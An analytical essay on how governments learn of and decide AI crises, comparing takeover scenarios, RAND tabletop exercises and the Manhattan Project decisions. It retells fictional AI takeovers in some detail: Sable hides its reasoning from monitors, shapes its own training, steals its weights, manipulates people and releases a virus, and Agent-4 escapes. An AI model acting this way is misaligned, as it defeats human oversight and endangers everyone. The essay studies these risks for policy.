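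So far the forecast's political predictions have done worse than its technical ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judged in May 2026 that most of its predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for any such project. Some deadlines run to 2028 or later, so this verdict is provisional. But the record so far is a reason not to trust a scenario's political predictions merely because its technical ones came true.

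Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, worried about what officials would do if they believed Aschenbrenner. A government convinced that the contest with China will be settled within three years could justify almost anything, including nationalising labs, excluding foreign researchers or banning some large models. These measures might damage the collaboration needed to make AI safe. He cited the red scares and the domino theory as exaggerated fears that led the United States into terrible decisions. He proposed using the extra time he expected to have, perhaps a decade, for safety research and building trust between countries.

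Kannegieter's argument that such measures are unnecessary depends on slow progress, and his technical reasons for expecting it have not held up well. His warning about panic applies even if progress is fast, because a government can overreact to a real danger. He also cited a 2024 remark by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's internal models were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. If that were still true, officials could learn most of what a lab's models can do by using its free ones. But Murati was describing only one company at that time, and the secrecy in *AI 2027* comes from a gap between internal and public models that opens later.

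### Sable: a takeover that nobody reports

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. In the book's story about an AI called Sable, what officials know hardly matters because the company training Sable doesn't know what the AI is doing either. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the company, Galvanic, runs Sable overnight on 200,000 AI chips to work on famous mathematical problems. After an hour, Sable is thinking in a form that Galvanic's monitoring tools can no longer read. It works out that training on the night's successes will reinforce certain patterns of thought, and it uses those patterns to plant a plan in its future versions. The engineers are pleased with the results and release Sable to corporate customers a few days later.

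Copies of Sable then steal the model's weights and set up an independent base on 2,000 chips. Over at least five months they earn and steal money, manipulate people and sabotage rival labs. Sable then arranges for a virus to escape from a research institute in San Francisco. The virus feels like a mild cold but gives people cancer about a month later. By the time the authorities learn about it, it has spread around the world, and they still don't know about Sable. Governments and companies respond by devoting every AI chip in the world to Sable-mini, a smaller version of Sable that designs treatments for individual patients. This is the only large decision humanity makes, and it gives Sable control of more hardware.

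In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they made the company careless partly because real companies are careless and partly because this was easier to write. A more cautious company would have required a story set later, with a smarter AI. They call the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity in general, one of the weakest points in the plot, but maintain that somebody would slip up eventually.

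### Scenarios in which governments act early

In a scenario by Zweibelson in *Expeditions with MCUP*, a journal of the Marine Corps University Press, policymakers regulate AI under pressure from a frightened public. Some companies sue to prevent a government takeover, but the Supreme Court permits it. In 2027, China announces a breakthrough based partly on stolen American work, and later that year Washington uses emergency powers to seize control of OpenAI's systems and others like them. If events went this way, officials would not be late to learn about the danger, since they find out at roughly the same time as everyone else, and lab executives would not share in the decision, since they lose in court.

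*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*, depicts a much more capable government. In it, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a verified deal between the two countries that bans runaway intelligence explosions. Even this slowdown would be disorienting, because the economy would double in size about once a year and just 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly, which would also make it harder for a single committee to control everything.

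*AI 2040* recommends that companies publish continuously instead of choosing when to brief officials, and that governments agree on limits before a crisis. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of an *AI 2027* co-author, calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The recommendations show which parts of *AI 2027* the writers consider changeable, but not that they now expect governments to be well informed.

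### Would three more months have helped?

If late information makes these takeovers possible, informing officials earlier should prevent them. One way to test this is to suppose that officials had found out three months sooner and everything else had stayed the same.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 doesn't exist yet in July, three months before the October leak. OpenBrain could have told the president then only that it wasn't sure whether Agent-3 was honest. He might have ordered a pause. But in the race ending, the committee sees much stronger evidence about a more dangerous model in October and still votes to continue, so the takeover would probably have happened even if the president had been told in July.

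The three-lab scenario is more sensitive to timing. OpenBrain's researchers circulate their memo at the end of September, and early in October Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of the model. If the president orders the shutdown on 25 October, 15 days after the memo leaks, then showing him the memo on 30 September would have moved the order to 15 October, assuming he took equally long to decide. That would still have been after the theft. To prevent the escape, he would have had to suspend Agent-4 within days and investigate afterwards.

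Three months would make more difference than ten days. In July, rumours are already circulating that Agent-3 is only pretending to be aligned, and the new law lets the Energy Department examine OpenBrain's models. Tests in November suggest that Agent-3 may be misaligned. If officials had run them in July and stopped OpenBrain from using Agent-3 in its research, Agent-4 might never have existed. But the July tests would have been weaker, because Elara-3 was only just coming into use.

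For Sable, the answer depends on when the three months begin. Three months before the authorities understand the epidemic, Sable has probably already escaped and is running on computers that Galvanic doesn't control. Yudkowsky and Soares think that is too late, and that a superintelligence has to be stopped before anyone creates it. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they argue that better cybersecurity and checks on DNA orders would hardly slow one down, because it would find another way to act.

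This argument is convincing for a superintelligence, but Sable isn't one yet. It can't safely redesign itself until three years after leaving the lab, and until then it needs human power stations and chip factories. A government that knew about Sable before the virus escaped could at least try to find the stolen copy and switch off the commercial ones. That might fail, but the supplement's argument doesn't show that it must. Three months before the overnight run, a government could have forbidden the run. But Sable hadn't made its plan yet, so officials would have had to act on more general warning signs.

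Aschenbrenner, whose project is not a takeover story, wants officials to understand the situation a couple of years ahead. They need that long to secure the labs and prepare the people in charge, so three months would be far too little time.

### Forecast or convenience?

The argument for treating late information as a genuine forecast is that it recurs when the plot changes. In the three-lab scenario, the government is more competent, has legal access to models and can consult a rival lab, yet Agent-4 still escapes before the president acts. Aschenbrenner, who wants the government in charge, also expects it to be late. The causes are ordinary too, since companies know their own models best, officials have other concerns, and a normal delay matters more when research is fast. The agreement between writers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both came from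 OpenAI and two of the scenarios share a publisher.

If officials in a story find out early and stop the project, there is no takeover, and few people would read about a cancelled training run. We should therefore expect published scenarios to show officials knowing less than they will in reality, even if every writer is honest. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this about Galvanic, and the same reasoning applies to governments. *AI 2040* shows that a writer with a different purpose can easily have officials act in time.

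The three-month test suggests that both sides exaggerate the importance of notification. The race ending of *AI 2027* doesn't depend on a late briefing, because the committee makes the wrong choice after hearing the evidence. Sable's takeover doesn't either, because Galvanic has nothing to report. It depends on Galvanic failing to notice what its model is doing, and the three-lab plot depends on the same kind of failure when OpenBrain misses the theft. The writer's convenience matters most in these failures to notice. Making officials slower or quicker in the story can't show whether a real model could hide so well.

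| Scenario | When the executive learns | Channel | Who decides | Does the decision change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, three labs | Summer 2027 about Neuro-2; October about Agent-4 | Hospital deaths, then a leak and government tests | The president; later a joint committee and the White House | Partly: Agent-4 loses OpenBrain's computers but has already escaped |
| Situational Awareness | Gradually, by about 2026 or 2027 | Visible progress, alarming demonstrations, perhaps the discovery of spies | The government, with Congress; labs as partners or contractors | He expects so, if the project is competent |
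| Sable | After the virus has spread, and not about Sable itself | The epidemic | Galvanic before the release; afterwards mostly Sable | No: the response gives Sable more computing power |
| Zweibelson | By 2027 | Public alarm and China's announcement | The government, with the Supreme Court's approval | Yes: the state takes control of the leading systems |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Before superintelligence, with continuous disclosure as the aim | Openness by the labs and outside checks | The American and Chinese governments | Yes: superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 |

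## RAND's simulated White House meetings on an AI crisis

RAND runs a series of crisis games called the "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council. They hear about an AI crisis and have two hours to work out what to recommend to the president. The organisers invent the crisis, but the players decide how officials respond, which in a written scenario is up to the writer. Some players have held the jobs they are playing.

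### The Principals Committee

The heads of the main departments meet as the Principals Committee to discuss a security problem before it reaches the president. The national security adviser chairs the committee. Each president sets the membership, which normally includes the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense, energy and homeland security, the attorney general and the White House chief of staff. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, usually attend as advisers. The president doesn't attend, but receives the committee's recommendation or, if the members can't agree, a set of options.

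Everyone on the Principals Committee is an official, so company chief executives have no seat. The president can ignore the committee's advice or dismiss its members. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, by contrast, includes company leaders and makes binding decisions. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a later post from the AI Futures Project, describes the chief executive as "only one of several stakeholders" on the Oversight Committee and calls the committee's concentration of power undesirable.

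### Two hours and two turns

Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is an average of 13 or 14 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. The detailed results below come from 20 runs of three scenarios.

- Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, ran six times, opens with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks for government support.
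- Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran four times, opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the committee learns that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories.
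- Viral Uplift, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten times with 119 participants, involves a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons.

In each turn, an expert briefs the players, who can ask questions. The facilitator, playing the national security adviser, then leads a discussion of goals and options, including courses of action drawn up by the players' imaginary staffs. In Robot Insurgency, the first briefing combines intelligence reports with public information and doesn't identify who launched the attack. Players don't need to prepare. They represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate its current head.

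For Robot Insurgency, RAND invited officials from the defense, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, along with analysts from RAND, universities and think tanks. People who worked or had worked in government filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four groups. One group consisted entirely of them, including three former or serving principals. In another, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues pool the groups' results, so a finding reported for every run also holds for the group of officials, but one reported for only one or two runs could have come from people who had never attended a White House meeting.

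### Who launched the attack?

In every run of Robot Insurgency, the players' first concern was who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If it was China, players would consider it an act of war and want to pre-empt further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks.

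In these meetings a quick decision could do more harm than a slow one, although the lags for detection, notification and decision are measured as if each day of delay were a loss. A committee that blamed China in the first week and sent forces towards Taiwan would have antagonised the country whose help it needed in the second week. Players avoided this problem partly by looking for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

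Next they wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and the uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive action. They also asked which systems they could shut down without shutting down everything, and how the shutdown would affect the economy. They had no good list of vulnerable infrastructure, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's broad sectors instead.

Once they knew that the attackers were rogue agents, players in every run wanted international cooperation, including with China, and wished that a back channel to Beijing already existed. They also wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how, with ideas ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Many players thought that an effective response might already be nearly impossible, in which case the committee had learned what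 it was dealing with too late.

The players' main complaint was that the government had no plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. It also lacked secure communications, working backups for critical infrastructure and the means to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. In Viral Uplift, the highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Players in both scenarios therefore wanted the government to detect and understand threats itself, which a rule requiring companies to report would only partly achieve.

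### Companies as helpers

Smith and colleagues don't record any player asking to bring an executive into the meeting, but players did think they would need companies' help. They noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, that the owners of the affected networks hold the information on what the AI is doing, and that the government can't shut down robots without help from the firms that make and run them. Some wanted the government to have its own team for analysing models, while others suggested partnering quickly with the labs.

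The companies have more bargaining power in Two Moonshots, where one of them claims to have AGI. Players wanted a way to check the claim and a framework for working with the labs. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy rules, and identified opportunities to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data. The government could provide all of this substantial help without giving the labs a vote.

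RAND's players recognised that the government depended on AI companies, which is why executives help make the decision in *AI 2027*, but they proposed partnerships with the companies instead. This is some evidence against the claim that executives will join officials in making the decision. However, nobody in the room could refuse a partnership. A real chief executive might demand a share of control in return for the company's engineers, and the players would then have had to agree or use legal force.

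The method lets organisers include companies. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how RAND used an earlier version in the 1990s to study attacks on computer networks, with participants who included representatives of the telecommunications and information systems industries. Companies may also act without waiting for a committee. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five RAND exercises, argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage AI's risks in time, so businesses and civil society may have to fill some of the gaps.

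### Where the players split

Players of Two Moonshots disagreed about what AGI would mean. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead were more willing to consider measures that might destabilise relations with China.

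OpenBrain's Oversight Committee has much the same debate in October 2027, and executives help argue for continuing. In RAND's exercise, people playing officials made a similar case with no executives present. Keeping company leaders off the committee might therefore change the decision less than critics of joint committees hope.

Earlier notice wouldn't have settled this dispute either. Predd and colleagues found that players' views of how much time they had to act depended on how they defined AGI, so two people could hear the same briefing and disagree about whether the government had weeks or years. Players who saw a decisive advantage in being first also favoured responses that would require the government to bypass its usual processes. This gives some support to the idea that urgency concentrates power, though it doesn't show that companies would share that power.

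Officials under time pressure might also let AI make some decisions. After a US Army cyber wargame involving industry officials, General Eubank told reporters that the main lesson was the need to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the military may have to let agents take high-stakes actions that only humans can authorise today. In every run of Robot Insurgency, at least some players thought that defending against AI attacks would require AI.

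In two runs of Robot Insurgency, players also argued over whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, and neither group reached a consensus. Supporters compared the idea to civil defence, while opponents feared vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. In Viral Uplift, players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

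### The briefing always arrives

RAND's scenarios fix in advance when American intelligence notices the Chinese programme and how long it takes to identify the rogue agents, so the exercises can't test whether a real committee would learn of the threat in time. The company in Two Moonshots comes forward because it wants help, and the meeting would not happen if it preferred to keep its model secret.

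The briefings are also honest, and RAND's players had no reason to distrust the expert in front of them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, the committee fails because Agent-5 controls what its members see. Players in one RAND run raised a related concern, that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications.

The exercises are better evidence of which facts experienced people ask for when facing a decision, which options they consider and what divides them. But the organisers choose who meets, and they give no seats to Congress, the courts or allied governments, so the small committee is part of the design. The exercise also can't measure the decision lag, because nobody plays the president and it stops at a recommendation.

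Smith and colleagues say that future players of Robot Insurgency may be able to analyse the attack and identify its source quickly. If those players choose differently from the first four groups, that would suggest that better information changes the decision. It would not show how a real government could get that information.

### European cabinets and a national champion

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises that used the same two-turn method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable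 model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer contain the problem.

The Europeans spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. Like the Americans, they lacked an independent way to assess the AI. They had to rely on what the developer chose to share, including its possibly biased account of the risks. They discussed using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information, much as the White House in *AI 2027* adds terms to OpenBrain's defence contract.

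The developer had no seat in the cabinet, but ministers could not comfortably act against it, because that meant admitting the government had backed the wrong project and accepting the political and economic consequences. A company can therefore influence a decision without taking part in it, so a list of committee members may not include everyone who shaped the outcome.

The European results fit the claim about late information better than anything in the American exercises, since the officials knew about the attacks but depended on the company to explain the danger. The results aren't independent confirmation, though, because RAND helped design both series and the organisers wrote a scenario in which the government had funded the developer and couldn't test its model.

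### Games in which companies have a side

In Intelligence Rising, another series of games, companies have their own teams. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), there are typically four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a full game takes four to five hours. Officials have to bargain with company players who can refuse them, and RAND's exercises have no such players. But this format makes bargaining more or less inevitable, so it can't show that a president would choose to share power with a lab.

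These exercises can include legislators as well. Members of two House committees took part in *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A bipartisan group played the US government against an AI agent playing the Chinese government.

The AI Futures Project's own exercises are the closest to *AI 2027*. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one in which AI develops as fast as in the scenario, one player represents the whole AI safety community, and another plays a rogue AI. These exercises are poor evidence for the scenario's picture of government because the scenario is partly based on them. The project has also run versions in which the American or Chinese government is unusually competent and worried about AI, so how well a government performs depends partly on how the organisers tell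 its player to act.

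## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1946

No organiser ensured that the officials who dealt with the atomic bomb were briefed, as one did for the players in RAND's exercises. Scientists first had to persuade President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb was possible. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built it, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, his successor, Harry Truman, knew little or nothing about the project. An atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima less than four months later.

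### From Einstein's letter to a decision

Early in 1939, news spread from Berlin that scientists had split the uranium atom. Many physicists in the United States saw the danger immediately, but persuading busy officials was "at first slow going", according to the Department of Energy's *Early Government Support*. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Europe, asked Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, because Einstein was famous and knew Roosevelt. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that the German government seemed to be supporting the research.

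Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt informally, discussed the letter with him on 11 October, 70 days later. According to the FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011), Sachs delivered the letter that day, having been delayed by the outbreak of war. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt had already received it but took two months to find time for Sachs. The two official histories therefore disagree about whether Roosevelt was informed late or was slow to act.

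Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the cost, but Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next morning. On 19 October, Roosevelt announced a board made up of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). It first met two days later, on a Saturday, according to SHIPS Education's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*.

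Strictly speaking, the decision lag was about a day. But the new Advisory Committee on Uranium moved slowly. In July 1941, 21 months after its first meeting, the government still didn't know whether a bomb was practical. Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of wartime research, had just read a second National Academy of Sciences review and found it disappointing.

A few days later Bush received a draft report from a group of British scientists codenamed the MAUD Committee. They estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would produce an enormous explosion. Existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and it could be ready in about two years. Einstein's letter had offered only a possibility. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* explains that the British draft impressed Washington because it contained a plan and because Bush and Roosevelt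 respected the scientists behind it.

Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt said he could find the money, and told Bush to hurry with research but to come back before building anything. In November Bush sent him an American study that confirmed the main British conclusions. Roosevelt returned it on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and the advice to keep it in Bush's own safe. By then Bush had already started the work, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The department considers Roosevelt's approval of the full programme on 28 December 1942 almost inevitable after so many smaller commitments.

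Very few people discussed policy during these months. In March 1942, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) listed a group of five: Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall, the chemist James Conant, and Bush himself. The budget director joined one meeting to discuss funding. This Top Policy Group included no company executives, but Bush and Conant helped judge a programme they also managed.

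| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Date of Einstein's letter to Sachs's meeting with Roosevelt | 70 days |
| That meeting to the first session of the Uranium Committee | 10 days |
| That meeting to Roosevelt's "OK" of January 1942 | 831 days |
| That meeting to his approval of the full programme | 1,174 days |
| Arrival of the MAUD draft to Bush's briefing of Roosevelt | About three months |
| Arrival of the MAUD draft to Roosevelt's "OK" | About six months |

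Most of the delay came after Roosevelt had heard the warning. Delivering the letter in August would probably have gained little, because officials lacked evidence good enough to justify a huge programme. The government moved much faster after a second group of experts, in Britain, reported such evidence, though the attack on Pearl Harbor also created urgency.

Whether Roosevelt acted too late depends on what he was trying to do. Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The German programme never came close, so in hindsight Roosevelt had time to spare. If the aim was to use the bomb against Germany, he was too late, since Germany surrendered about ten weeks before the first test. Nobody in 1941 could have known that the German programme would fall so far short or when Germany would surrender.

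### What Truman knew

Truman came close to discovering the secret in 1943. As a senator, he led an investigation of waste and corruption in war production, and in June his committee began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the government was building a plutonium works. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed. Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) recalled in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the War Department also turned down the committee's plan to visit.

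Historians disagree about how much Truman learned about the project before Roosevelt died. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* says he didn't know it existed. But Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011) says Truman came to understand something of its purpose and even leaked it to a constituent. In either case, he had no official account of the project.

Truman still had no access after becoming vice president in January 1945. His predecessor, Wallace, had been a member of the Top Policy Group, so Wallace's access had evidently come from Roosevelt's trust in him rather than from the office. Nobody prepared Truman to take over, even though the vice president's main constitutional purpose is to replace the president at short notice.

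Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Stimson mentioned the bomb to Truman shortly after Truman took office. On 24 April Stimson (1945), in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, asked for a meeting as soon as possible and said he had not urged one earlier because of the pressure on the new president. He and Groves briefed Truman the next day, 13 days after Roosevelt's death and 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

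Groves brought a 23-page report on the project's history, factories, money and plans. Stimson's three-page *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) predicted that a weapon able to destroy a city would be ready within four months, and warned that America could not stay the only country able to make one. The meeting lasted 45 minutes at most. Groves later remembered that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like reading papers. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much new material in that time.

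Three months later, Truman may still have misunderstood the plan. On 25 July, the day his generals received the order to attack, he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. Wellerstein thinks Truman believed what he wrote, but acknowledges that most scholars read the entry differently.

Wellerstein also doubts that Truman expected two bombs within days of each other. On 24 July, Stimson showed Truman a telegram with dates of about 6 August and 24 August, but only for the plutonium design, which the project had already tested. The telegram didn't mention the untested uranium bomb, which was nearly ready and destroyed Hiroshima. If Wellerstein is right, the 13-day lag understates how late the information was, because Truman lacked facts he needed even after the briefings.

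### The Interim Committee

At the April briefing, Stimson told Truman that he was setting up a committee, and a week later he asked him to approve it. He called it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to want a permanent commission after the war. Its official task included "temporary war controls and later publicity", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). The committee was also to recommend how to use the bomb.

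Stimson chaired the committee. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* names the other members as Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton and James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state. George Harrison, an aide to Stimson, chaired meetings in his absence. Four scientists who worked on the project, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur, formed a scientific panel to advise the committee.

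The most important meeting, on 31 May, lasted a little over five hours. Members discussed the attack on Japan along with progress on the bomb, secrecy, whether to tell the Soviet Union and what to do about "undesirable scientists". They wanted the greatest possible psychological effect, and agreed that the best target was an important war plant with many workers, surrounded by workers' houses, which would have had families in them. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, reports that the historian Barton Bernstein sees this choice as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing.

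On 1 June the committee heard from Walter Carpenter of DuPont, James White of Tennessee Eastman, George Bucher of Westinghouse and James Rafferty of Union Carbide, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Their companies did much of the industrial work, which makes them the nearest equivalent to the executives on OpenBrain's Oversight Committee, but they came as witnesses and had no vote.

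The same day, the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson briefed Truman on 6 June. The committee had no authority to order an attack, and Stimson had promised from the start that its recommendations would go to the president first.

### Objections from the project's scientists

In Chicago, where much of the early work on plutonium had taken place, some scientists opposed a surprise attack. Arthur Compton appointed a committee under the physicist James Franck to consider the question. The Franck Report, largely the work of Eugene Rabinowitch, argued in June 1945 that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long and that using the bomb on Japan would help start a nuclear arms race. Franck and his colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first.

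Franck took the report to Washington, and the question of a demonstration went to the scientific panel, which included Compton. On 16 June the Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. But its members could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The Interim Committee met again on 21 June and reaffirmed its earlier advice. Bard soon had second thoughts and favoured giving Japan some warning.

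Truman probably never saw the Franck Report. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard that asked the president to tell Japan the surrender terms and let it respond before he used the bomb. The petition never got through the chain of command. Szilard had reached the president through Einstein and Sachs in 1939, but by 1945 he worked for a government project, and his message had to pass through officials who wanted to go ahead with the bombing.

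Unlike the memo about Agent-4, the Franck Report didn't leak during the crisis. The government had most of the relevant facts, and Stimson's advisers had considered the main objection. But the government failed to pass dissent up to the president, and requiring companies to notify the government would not fix that.

### Did the committee decide anything?

In the Department of Energy's official account, Truman decided to drop the bomb without warning, on the advice of Stimson and the Interim Committee. Many historians think he and the committee had little left to decide. The military chose the Pacific island of Tinian as the base for the atomic bombers in February 1945, while Roosevelt was still alive. Officers and scientists were already discussing Hiroshima as a target in late April, a month before the committee's main meeting. Groves wrote in his report for the April briefing that the target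 had always been Japan.

Burr describes the dispute over Truman's role in the decision to use the bomb. Bernstein holds that Truman never questioned the assumption that America would use it. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans". Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue instead that Truman made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. The National Security Archive (2017), a research group that publishes declassified records, is closer to Bernstein and Norris, and concludes that Truman later claimed more responsibility than the evidence supports.

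In an interview around 1963, Groves dismissed the idea that the president had written a formal order naming a place and a date. His account is weak evidence, because he was defending his own role and had already told the story in his memoirs. The dates are better evidence. Planning for the attack was far advanced before the committee existed, which suggests its members mostly approved what others had already decided.

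Higher officials could still change the plan. Groves wanted to bomb Kyoto first, but Stimson had it taken off the target list, and Truman supported him at the Potsdam conference in July. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki attack, Groves told Marshall in a memo that the next bomb would soon be ready. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to use it without the president's express authority. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because he couldn't bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people.

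Truman could therefore have stopped the earlier attacks too, and he could decide very quickly when he chose to intervene. This counts against the claim that a small committee makes the decisive choice. A small circle controlled the bomb, but the Interim Committee was only one part of it, and Stimson probably mattered more than the committee he chaired. Hewlett and Anderson (1962), in *The New World*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought that no one was in a better position than Stimson to influence the arrival of nuclear energy. Their access to classified files makes the book valuable, but the commission had an obvious interest in the account, and its officials could alter the text.

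### Congress before and after Hiroshima

Roosevelt's administration deliberately kept Congress uninformed. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush warned Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy, and asked for money the president could spend at his discretion. Wellerstein writes that Bush also feared legislators would dismiss the bomb as science fiction. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew about the bomb, according to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

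By February 1945 the project's secrecy was causing trouble with Congress. The War Department had spent $1.2 billion, much of it from general funds for engineering and war production, and 120,000 people were working at the project's sites. Members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and mysterious building work. Congressman Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military spending, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson assured him and two colleagues that the project was vital, but said he didn't know its nature himself. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough cost breakdown, which he thought would satisfy Engel for now, and to consider letting four trusted legislators visit the main sites.

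Officials kept the purpose of the bomb project secret, though the project itself was too large to hide. Congress could at any time have forced officials to disclose that purpose by refusing money, but its leaders accepted the administration's word that secrecy was necessary to win the war.

The Interim Committee had drafted a law for controlling atomic energy, which became the May–Johnson bill. After Hiroshima, on 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. Groves, Bush and Conant told a House committee that the commission it would create needed sweeping powers. According to Atomic Archive, Lawrence, Fermi and, with misgivings, Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and at the uranium works in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, objected. Critics feared that the bill would leave the military in control.

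In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. His committee held public hearings. On 1 February 1946, Truman thanked him for helping the public understand the problem (Truman, 1946, *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*). The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House by 265 to 79. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

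The committee thus had most influence over post-war policy, the subject on which outsiders could most easily overrule it. Congress could replace its bill, but nobody could reopen the decision to bomb Hiroshima. Open debate was still limited, because the act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses of Congress, that had exclusive access to much of the information and did much of its work in secret. A small group was still in control, but it now included elected legislators.

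### What carries over to AI

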